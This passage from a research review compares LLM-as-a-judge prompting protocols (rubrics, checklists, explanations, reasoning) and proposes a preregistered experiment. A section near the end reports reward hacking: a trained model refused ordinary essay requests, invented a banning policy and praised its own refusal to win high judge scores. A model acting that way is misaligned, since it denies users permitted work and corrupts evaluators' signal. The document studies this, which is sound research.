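| Two-round debate between roles | 68.4% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% |

Seven of the 14 alternatives were significantly more accurate than the short prompt, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. One of the seven is a kind of checklist: the judge writes up to three questions about the request, most important first, and can see them while it compares the answers. Unlike the checklist in He and colleagues' experiment, this one has no rule that more yes answers should mean a higher score.

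More than half of the benefit of a reference answer seems to come from working out what a good answer would look like. A reference from GPT-4o added 1.5 points to the average, and one that the judge wrote itself added 0.9. Better information explains part of the gains. Writing more text before the verdict doesn't explain them, because a brief explanation slightly lowered accuracy.

The gains all came from LLMBar, though. None of the seven successful protocols did significantly better than the short prompt on MT-Bench or InstruSum, and a few did significantly worse.

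One of the failures looks like label noise and another like a criterion shift. The debate protocol, in which a model argues with itself in several roles, had accuracies of 68.4%, 53.4%, 65.7% and 61.7%. Flipping 13% of the short prompt's verdicts at random would lower its accuracies to similar levels (68.3%, 52.6%, 65.3% and 61.8%). Debate also made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found the same problem with another debate system. With debate, the share of easy pairs on which Qwen3-4B's verdict changed with answer order rose from 13% to 33%.

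Judging one aspect of quality per call made verdicts less dependent on order and improved their agreement with the human labels on ordinary pairs and on MT-Bench. But accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell to 42.3%, and random errors can't push accuracy below 50%. The judges' criterion had shifted, so they picked the impressive but wrong answer more often than not. A developer who tested this protocol only on chat votes would have missed the shift and concluded that the protocol was an improvement.

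### Answers that can be checked

The largest gains come from items that have a right answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* used small Qwen 3 models, which have had training in step-by-step reasoning that a user can switch on or off. The researchers compared reasoning with several ways of elaborating the prompt while reasoning was off. These are the results on RewardBench for the 4-billion-parameter model:

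| Protocol | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning items | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
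| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the average across the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. It added 19 points on both the hard chat and the reasoning items but only 1 on ordinary chat, where scores were already high.

Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, since a majority vote of three verdict-only runs used more computation and added less than a point. If the verdict-only judge had made its errors at random, equally often on every item, the vote would have raised accuracy on the reasoning items from 77% to about 87%. It reached 77.8%, so the judge would repeat nearly all of its errors if run again. Checking the answer can remove such errors even though averaging can't.

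This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that explanations narrow a judge's scores and often make them less accurate. Their judges wrote short explanations and had no special training in reasoning. Also, the task here is to name a winner, and explanations had helped small judges with that task too.

If the correct answer is already known, a developer can give it to the judge. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, started with a fairly careful protocol. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared two answers in writing before scoring them, and the team averaged the scores over both orders of the answers. The labels matched human ones 78% of the time on open questions but only 48% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The judge tended to reward detail and style, even in wrong answers.

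Li and colleagues then split the work for multiple-choice and mathematics questions into stages:

1. The judge compares the final result in each answer with the standard solution.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, and two wrong answers count as a tie.
3. The judge compares the reasoning only in pairs where both answers are correct.

Under the staged protocol, label accuracy rose from 48.1% to 82.2% on multiple-choice questions and from 55.6% to 80.0% on mathematics, while labelling cost about 9% more. The standard solutions probably account for most of the improvement. Some of it comes from skipping hard cases, because the protocol no longer required ranking pairs of wrong answers and the accuracy figures exclude ties.

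The team trained one model on each set of labels and had people evaluate the results on 240 requests. The model trained on the original labels won more comparisons against the starting model than it lost, even though the share of satisfactory answers fell by 4.6 percentage points (11 answers). With the staged labels, that share rose by 2.1 points (5 answers). The comparison is suggestive at best, because these changes are small and the second model also trained on about 1,000 extra harmful prompts.

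### How capable does the judge have to be?

Weaker judges have more to gain from a good protocol. When Liu, Shi and colleagues picked the best protocol for each judge on each dataset, Mistral-7B gained an average of 9.4 points over the short prompt, compared with 3.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. But picking the best of 14 results would produce a gain even if the protocols differed only by chance, and that gain would be larger for weak judges if, as is probable, their results vary more. Some gains also started from a very low base. Llama-2-7B improved by 23.5 points on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, but its accuracy with the short prompt was 42.5%, worse than guessing.

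A judge can also be too weak to benefit from an elaborate protocol. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the hard chat and safety items even with reasoning switched on, and a rubric made it slightly worse on safety. Training a judge to reason may also require a minimum size. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, one such training method reduced inconsistency on hard pairs by 21% for a 7-billion-parameter judge but increased it by 10% for a 3-billion-parameter judge.

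The same study's test of explanations fits this pattern. On hard pairs, removing explanations raised Qwen3-30B's inconsistency by about half but did not raise it for a few of the strongest judges. A strong judge may do enough of the comparison internally that writing it out adds little.

### Rules that a developer wants enforced

Some labels depend on a policy rather than on answer quality. Suppose a company wants its model to decline all questions about drug doses and refer users to a pharmacist. Most users would prefer a direct answer, and a judge asked which answer is better would probably agree with them. The judge could not work out the company's rule by reasoning, so the prompt has to state it.

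Safety is the one category where a rubric beat reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, by 95.3% to 87.7%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge the margin was larger, 84.5% to 71.7%. The safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise hedging, repeating harmful content and refusing harmless requests. A model can't derive all of those choices from first principles, since reasonable developers draw the lines in different places. (The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, so the rubrics may also have hinted at which kind of answer each subset counts as correct.)

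Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the separate question of how detailed a policy has to be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they tested whether a single general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could replace a long list. The largest models generalised well from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model with the general principle was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback.

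This is good evidence for short prompts, in a field where one might have expected them to fail. But Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles gave finer control over specific kinds of harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains the trade-off. A model fills in a vague principle from its training data, so the result may lean towards the views most common there, and developers may find that hard to notice before release. A general principle therefore works when the judge's idea of "good" is close to the developer's, which it isn't in the drug-dose example.

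### Matters of taste

The case for elaborate protocols is weakest for matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, where there is no fact to look up and often no policy to apply. Of the four datasets in *REIFE*, MT-Bench comes closest to testing taste. Only one of the 14 alternative protocols, judging one aspect per call, significantly improved agreement with MT-Bench's labels, by 1.8 points.

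Written criteria can still make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes "situational preference", in which a judge changes its criteria from one pair of answers to the next. For example, it might reward brevity when comparing two answers about vitamin D, then reward detail when comparing one of them with a third. To prevent this, the researchers had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. The share of pairs that received conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

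This directly supports the argument that standards keep the meaning of "better" from drifting. It also counts against the idea that instructions generally add noise, because here they reduced it. The experiment had no human labels, so we don't know whether the steadier labels were also closer to what people like. The researchers point out that, across 13 models, less consistent judges made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.88. But that relationship doesn't necessarily hold between two prompts for the same model. For example, judging by separate aspects made verdicts steadier but less accurate.

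### A checklist that trained a better model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) is the most direct counterexample to He and colleagues' poor result for checklists. Both experiments used DPO to train a small open model on labels from an open judge with about 70 billion parameters. *Checklists Are Better* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and included a comparison that used the same judge and almost the same prompt without the checklist.

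| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge rating four fixed aspects | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

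IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model meets explicit requirements, such as a format or a list of points to cover. A checklist should do well on such tests, and it came first on all three. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which are closer to general chat, the checklist beat the same judge without a checklist by about 4 points, but the Skywork reward model did better than both. Scores on these two benchmarks are corrected for style or length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gains.

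The checklists differed in almost every respect from the ones in He and colleagues' experiment. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote them after seeing several answers of varying quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail. Each checklist question had a weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored each question separately, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For requirements that code can verify, such as a word count, they also averaged in the result of a small program.

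Some of the improvement came from the extra information in the sample answers. When the same model wrote checklists from the request alone, the trained model did no better than the starting model on FollowBench (82.5) and slightly worse on IFEval (74.3), though its InFoBench score was unaffected (84.3). The programs helped less consistently. They improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FollowBench score, but a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training did better when the researchers left them out.

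One of the paper's examples suggests that a checklist can help the judge tell good responses from bad ones. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a good translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was accurate and complete, the judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

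Pair selection complicates the comparison here too. The researchers trained only on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question, and a judge without a checklist can't select pairs this way. The checklist scores were also less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench's hard chat items (80.7% against 89.9%), so again a scorer's test accuracy didn't predict how well its labels would train a model.

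Training with rubrics has also produced a model whose output human experts prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a model wrote research plans and a frozen copy of it graded them. For each goal, the grader used a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper on that problem. After training, machine-learning experts preferred the new model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. The grader was no more capable than the model it graded, so its advantage came from the information in the rubric, which came from the paper. In early runs the plans became much longer, because longer plans satisfy more rubric items by accident, and the researchers had to impose a strict length limit. The experts did not compare the plans with plans from a model trained without a rubric for the grader, so the 70% can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

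### When the trained model learns to fool the judge

Models can game both checklist and rubric rewards, and length was a mild form of this problem. The first checklist-trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the source of correct scores and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, some with reasoning and some without. They then used each small judge to reward a model during reinforcement learning and scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

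Rubrics improved the labels. Giving an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But GPT-OSS-120B had written the rubrics, so the judge was getting hints from the model whose scores it had to match. After training on those scores, the judge reached 87.8 without rubrics and 89.7 with them.

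The small further gain did not prevent gaming. Judges without reasoning gave the trained models almost perfect scores by the end, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the same models fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and the judge with rubrics had the same problem.

Models trained by reasoning judges scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B, but one of them did so with a trick. Asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, it refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy in all of them. On Arena-Hard's creative writing requests, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers added rules against the trick to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, but it still gave such answers high scores.

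To produce this result, the judges had to reason and also be trained on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one trained on that reasoning and one trained only to match the final scores, had nearly the same agreement with GPT-OSS-120B (85.9 and 85.1). Only the models trained with the first judge scored highly when GPT-OSS-120B graded them.

DPO gives a model less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers until it finds some that the judge overrates, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs written before the judge labelled them. A rubric may therefore label those pairs well but fail as a reward, so its failure as a reward is weak evidence that the labels were bad.

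## What experiment would show whether instructions or explanations add noise?

He et al. never tested guidelines or explanations with one answer at a time, and many other comparisons changed the items or the human reference along with the prompt. A research group could fill these gaps without training any models by having the same judges label the same pairs under every combination of the disputed features, then comparing the labels with new human votes.

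### Twelve protocols on the same pairs

Each prompt would show either one answer or two. It would include no guidelines, general guidelines or task-specific guidelines, and it would ask for either an explanation before the scores or no explanation. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 protocols. The general guidelines could be a short description of each score, and the task-specific ones could be a few criteria written for the request. The judge would always score each answer from 0 to 9, and it would score pairs of answers in both orders. The prompt would not tell the judge to base the score on how many criteria an answer meets, because that would be a separate change.

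Testing every combination of features matters because the effect of one can depend on another. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), a judge rated teaching questions for depth and openness. With a vague rubric, explaining first clearly improved its ratings of depth but did little for openness. With a revised rubric, the pattern reversed, which an experiment with only one rubric would have missed. Testing every combination is also practical. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) ran all 27 combinations of three prompt features on 164 coding problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 runs.

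Four judges would cover a useful range, from a small open model to a frontier one, since removing explanations has affected weak and strong judges differently. Many judges generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which would undermine the "no explanation" condition. The group should switch that reasoning off or, where it can't, use the lowest setting and report that setting.

The experiment would use 12,000 pairs of newly written answers, one pair per request. The requests would fall into three equal groups: questions with checkable answers, requests with explicit requirements, and open requests where the choice is mostly a matter of taste. Using new answers reduces the risk that a judge's training data included the labels.

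### Votes from people who have not seen the rubric

Five people would vote on each pair without seeing any guidelines. Showing them the guidelines would unfairly favor the elaborate protocols, because the judge and the voters would be applying the same text. Experts would also label the checkable answers for correctness.

It would help to collect several votes per pair, because a single vote doesn't show whether most people would agree with it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), judges compared pairs of chatbot answers on which one user had already voted. On the 2,351 pairs where three low-cost judges all named a winner, all three contradicted the user 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with users had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have made choices that most people would reject, and one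 vote per pair can't show which.

Another five people should label a sample of the pairs with the general guidelines in front of them. If a protocol moves labels away from the free votes and towards these five people's labels, its annotators are applying the guidelines correctly, whether or not users like the result.

Human votes would account for most of the cost. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, 60,000 votes would cost about $40,000. Running every protocol once with every judge would take about 1.2 million calls. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 calls in their rubric-editing experiment. At that rate, the calls would cost roughly $2,100, though long explanations would raise the price.

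### Controls that isolate a cause

Adding guidelines to a prompt changes its content and makes it longer. To separate the two effects, the group can replace the guidelines with irrelevant text of equal length. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) did this with coding assistants. Instructions that matched a project's software lowered Claude Sonnet 4's success rate by 4.2 points, and equally long instructions for unrelated software lowered it by 3.3, so most of the loss came from the added length. GPT-5.1 lost 1.3 points with the matching instructions and 0.2 with the irrelevant ones. The 1.3-point loss could be chance, but if it was real, the content probably caused it.

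Irrelevant text may distract a judge in a way that length alone does not. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) used a milder filler, a second copy of the original prompt. This barely changed Qwen3-4B's score on a tool-use test, from 22.9 to 23.6, while useful instructions of about the same total length raised it to 37.5. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a wordier version of the simple prompt. A labelling experiment could include both unrelated text and a wordier version of the simple prompt, because one might distract a judge even if the other does not.

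Paraphrases would show how much labels change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. If two wordings of the bare prompt differ as much as the bare prompt and the guidelines do, the guidelines have no demonstrated effect of their own. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten wordings that vary such things as the order of the descriptions and the role assigned to the judge. Two experts should confirm that they are equivalent, because a "paraphrase" that adds a criterion is a different protocol. (The random-clause control in Han and Kim's rubric experiment similarly separated the choice of clauses from the effect of rewriting.)

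To test explanations, one control is to have the judge give its scores first and its reasons afterwards, as in the *BoRP* (2026) prompt, where one sentence of evidence follows the score. Any difference between these scores and those from a prompt without explanations comes from the request for reasons. Any further change when the reasons come first comes from writing them before scoring. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that analysing first beat rating first on 85% of its measures, which suggests that writing the reasons first helped those older judges.

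Another control inserts an explanation that the judge wrote for a different pair. If this changes accuracy as much as the judge's explanation of the current pair does, the cause is probably the extra text rather than its reasoning. However, a mismatched explanation might confuse the judge. A more direct test uses pairs on which the judge contradicts itself between runs. The group would insert an explanation from a run that favoured one answer, then one from a run that favoured the other, and check whether the verdict changes to match. Reading the explanations cannot replace this test. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, its explanation still supported that verdict about two thirds of the time.

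Finally, people and a model would separately write task-specific criteria for the same subset of requests. They would see each request but not its answers. If only the model's criteria lower agreement with the votes, the problem is what the model wrote, not the use of criteria.

### Repeat the labels to separate noise from criterion shift

The group can plot each protocol's accuracy against the number of runs in a majority vote, since voting over many runs removes random errors but not consistent ones. If an elaborate protocol only adds label noise, its accuracy will eventually level off at the same point as the bare protocol's, but if it causes a criterion shift, its accuracy will level off lower.

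Suppose a bare protocol has a 70% chance of picking the right answer on every pair, and two elaborate protocols are right 66% of the time overall. The noisy one has a 66% chance on every pair. The shifted one has a 70% chance on nine tenths of the pairs, but leans towards the wrong answer on the rest and has only a 30% chance there. If errors are independent between runs, the majority verdicts are right this often:

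| Runs per pair | Bare | Elaborate, noisy | Elaborate, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| 9 | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Someone who stopped at nine runs might wrongly conclude that the noisy protocol's errors were systematic, because it falls further behind the bare one, from 4 points at one run to about 6 at nine. The two elaborate protocols also look nearly the same at nine runs, and the difference between them is clear only at 25. The experiment could include 25 runs on 1,500 of the pairs, which would require about 3.5 million more calls.

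Real judges repeat many of their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts from the same judge and measured how strongly its errors were correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Real curves will therefore rise less than those in the table and level off below 100%. A judge may misunderstand some pairs under any prompt, so the evidence comes from comparing the heights at which two protocols' curves level off.

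The pairs that do vary still need many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, but around 30% of the questions always produced the same verdict and a few split almost evenly. It took 11 runs, on average, to recover the 50-run majority with 95% probability. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the variation may be position bias. The new experiment should therefore count the two orders together as one run.

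The judge also has to sample its words with some randomness, or an error that depends on a chance choice of words will look systematic.

Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement across samples at a single prompt measures only the randomness of the model's output. Repeating the same prompt would not remove an error caused by an arbitrary phrase in the guidelines. The group should therefore produce a second curve in which each run uses a different paraphrase of the guidelines. If the gap between protocols closes on that curve but not with a fixed prompt, the wording caused the gap rather than the criteria.

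A gap that remains after both kinds of repetition is strong evidence of systematic error. To call it a criterion shift, the group should also find out what the judge overvalues, for example by testing whether its wrong verdicts favour longer answers or answers that satisfy more checklist items. Ordinary reliability checks can miss such a preference. Kishore simulated ratings in which AI scores rose more with length than human scores did. The AI ratings were highly consistent and agreed with the human ratings by every conventional standard, and only a direct test of the effect of length revealed the bias.

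Something similar happens when developers use judges to rank models. Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needed to identify which of two models users had voted better. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts in 22 of 23 comparisons. GPT-6 Luna could not reliably identify the users' choice in 16 of the 23, with up to 100 verdicts each. Those verdicts came from different requests, not repeated runs, but here too extra labels did not make up for a judge whose preferences differed from the users'.

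### A model of the variation

A simple statistical model puts the sources of variation side by side. Let $y_{ipr}$ be the score of the answer most people preferred minus the score of the other answer, for item $i$, protocol $p$ and run $r$. A positive value is a correct label. Then

$$y_{ipr} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ipr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap. For the vitamin D pair, the item term $a_i$ is how clearly judges prefer the short answer across protocols, compared with the average pair. The protocol term $b_p$ is how much a protocol widens or narrows the gap on all pairs. The protocol-by-item term $c_{ip}$ is how much the checklist shifts judgments towards the long answer on this pair in particular. The repeat term $\varepsilon_{ipr}$ changes from run to run.

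After averaging $n$ runs, the variance that comes from the last two terms is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma_c^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 1$, this is 1.5 for a single run and 0.61 for nine, and it never falls below 0.5, however many runs there are. $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ includes label noise, and $\sigma_c^2$ includes any criterion shift that affects some pairs more than others. A good guideline also changes the verdict on particular pairs, so $c_{ip}$ is not always an error. The human votes show which changes are improvements.

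Standard versions of this model assume the same $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for every protocol. The main question here is whether elaborate protocols have a larger one, so the group should estimate it separately for each protocol. The group also has to allow for differences in scale, because guidelines that spread the scores from a range of 5–8 to a range of 1–9 increase the run-to-run variance even if no label changes. It can do this by dividing the scores by their overall spread under each protocol or by counting reversed labels instead.

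Kishore adds terms for the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. In the simulated ratings, a single score had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would mean that scores rank the answers identically under any acceptable prompt and judge. Five runs of the same prompt raised this to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two judges raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the error sizes, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for real judges.

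A reliability figure also depends on the items. Zhu calculated a common measure of internal consistency and got 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The measure reflected how the answers and questions had been put together, and it couldn't distinguish a judge that made mistakes from one that made none. An experiment should therefore compare protocols on identical pairs and report the error variances next to any reliability ratio.

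### How many pairs are enough?

Every protocol labels the same pairs, so a comparison of two protocols depends only on the pairs where exactly one of them matches the human label. Such a pair scores +1 if protocol A matches and −1 if protocol B does, and all other pairs score 0. The average score is the difference in agreement, $\delta$. If a share $d$ of the pairs score +1 or −1, the variance of a single score is $d - \delta^2$.

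For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, $\delta$ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/N}$, which gives

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If exactly one protocol matches on 20% of pairs, a 2-point difference takes

$$N \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.20-0.0004)}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}900$$

pairs, and a 1-point difference about 15,700. So the 4,000 pairs of each kind are enough to detect a 2-point difference within that kind, and all 12,000 together are enough for about 1.1 points.

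Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns of an easy mistake in calculating the sample size for paired data. Many calculators give the size of one of two independent groups. Multiplying that by 1 minus the correlation between the protocols gives about half the required number, as in one of Kotawala's examples, where the result is 515 instead of 1,028. The matching significance test is McNemar's, which compares how many pairs only protocol A got right with how many only protocol B did. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary large-sample version and a variant called mid-p have more power than the "exact" version.

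Errors in the human labels increase the number of pairs required. If a fifth of the votes are wrong, a true 2-point difference shrinks to 1.2, and detecting it with one vote per pair takes about 10,900 pairs. If voters err independently, the majority of five votes is wrong only about 6% of the time, which reduces the requirement to about 5,000 pairs but raises the total to 25,000 votes. A group that only wanted to know which protocol agrees better with people would do better to collect one vote each on more pairs. The extra votes per pair are worth paying for because they show where people disagree and make the accuracy curves easier to interpret.

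### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A small experiment will miss most differences between two protocols, so failing to find one doesn't show that they are equally good. The near-zero effects of guidelines and explanations in He and colleagues' training runs therefore don't establish that these make no difference. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and conclude that the protocols are equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger.

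Two protocols would count as equivalent, with a margin of 2 points, if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay between −2 and +2. An estimated difference of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.7 gives an interval from −0.9 to 1.5, which meets this criterion. The same estimate with a standard error of 1.5 gives an interval from −2.2 to 2.8, which is inconclusive. If the true difference is zero and $d$ is again 20%, the experiment needs about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

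A developer who wants to save money by using the bare prompt may only need to show that it is no more than 2 points worse. This one-sided version of the test, called a non-inferiority test, takes about 3,100 pairs.

### Fix the analysis before seeing the labels

Twelve protocols form 66 pairs. With four judges and three kinds of item, that makes 792 possible comparisons, and about 40 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if no protocol had any effect. A researcher who favoured either side could find supporting examples.

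*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how this can happen without bad intentions. Researchers have to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. Kishore cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks in which about 31% of hypothesis tests led to wrong conclusions, depending on the configuration.

The remedy is to preregister the experiment, that is, to publish the prompts, the judges, the treatment of ties, the margins and the main comparisons before collecting any labels. Six main comparisons would be reasonable here:

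- one answer against two
- general guidelines against none
- task-specific guidelines against none
- an explanation against none
- whether the effect of guidelines depends on the number of answers shown
- whether the effect of explanations does

Everything else would be exploratory. For the six comparisons, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. At the strictest threshold, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6,000 pairs instead of 3,900. Tests of whether one effect depends on another need even more pairs, so the last two comparisons will detect only fairly large differences.

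Plans sometimes have to change, and readers can judge the changes if the plan is public. In their study of judge replacement, Han and Kim registered a plan to use six judges. They later dropped one for practical reasons, after seeing the results for three of the others, and disclosed the change and its timing.

### Could the judge replace a human annotator?

The best protocol of the 12 might still be too poor to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether it is good enough. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more with the remaining annotators. Suppose two people prefer the short vitamin D answer, one prefers the long one, and the judge picks the short one. When the test leaves out the dissenter, the judge matches both remaining people and the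 dissenter matches neither, so the judge does better on that item.

Over all items, let $\rho^f$ be the share on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if the data show that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for testing several of them. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. With plain prompts, none of the six models they tried passed on MT-Bench. Asking for an explanation lowered performance in 45% of cases, while adding four worked examples improved nearly all the judges.

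The original test assumes that the same people label all the items, which is unrealistic for 12,000 pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It draws three human votes for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares the agreement within the two sets of three. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if it raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. About 100 items are often enough.

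Omar and colleagues ran the test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 37.3% of them with a plain prompt, 35.3% when they reasoned first, and 41.3% with a majority vote over different prompts. Explanations therefore didn't improve the overall result here either, although most of the datasets were not about preferences between answers.

The test means little when people barely agree with one another. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2 on their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell short. The group should check agreement first, especially for matters of taste. It should also keep the test separate from the comparison of protocols, since two protocols can both pass even if one matches people's votes several points better.

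### What each result would mean

Several of these outcomes could occur together, and they may differ between judges and kinds of item.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The elaborate protocol is less accurate on one run but catches up with many | It adds label noise. More runs or a simpler prompt would fix it. |
| It levels off lower, and its errors favour longer answers or another common feature | It causes a criterion shift. More labels would not help. |
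| It catches up only when the runs use different paraphrases | The wording is at fault, and the criteria may be sound. |
| It matches free votes less well but matches people who had the guidelines better | It applies the guidelines as intended. The developer has to decide whose preference counts. |
| Irrelevant text of equal length does as much damage as the guidelines | Length or distraction is the problem, and not what the guidelines ask for. |
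| Explaining before the scores lowers accuracy, but explaining afterwards does not | Writing the reasons first changes the verdict for the worse. |
| A borrowed explanation has the same effect as the judge's own | The extra text matters more than the reasoning in it. |
| Model-written criteria lower agreement, but human-written ones do not | The quality of the criteria is the problem. |
| The damage appears only with two answers in the prompt, or only with weak judges | The warning against complexity holds for those cases and not in general. |
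| All the differences lie within the 2-point margin | The protocols are equivalent for practical purposes, and the cheapest is the best choice. |
| The confidence intervals extend beyond the margin on both sides | The experiment was too small to decide. |

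## What experiment would show whether the difference matters after training?

More accurate labels don't always lead to a better trained model. Training averages out some labelling errors and amplifies others, and the result also depends on which pairs the developer uses. To find out whether a protocol is worth using, a research group has to train some models on that protocol's labels and others on a different protocol's labels, then compare the models.

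### A test with two trained models

Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on summaries. They trained one reward model on labels from their bare prompt, which matched human preferences 76.1% of the time, and another on labels from a prompt with detailed instructions and an explanation, which matched 78.0% of the time. They then used each reward model to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. People preferred the summaries from the summariser trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

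So a gain of 1.9 points in agreement may have led to a noticeably better model. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two trained models, and that firm conclusions would need more rigorous experiments. The 59% is significantly different from 50%, but their test accounts only for chance variation between summaries, not between training runs. The prompts also differed in both instructions and explanations, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

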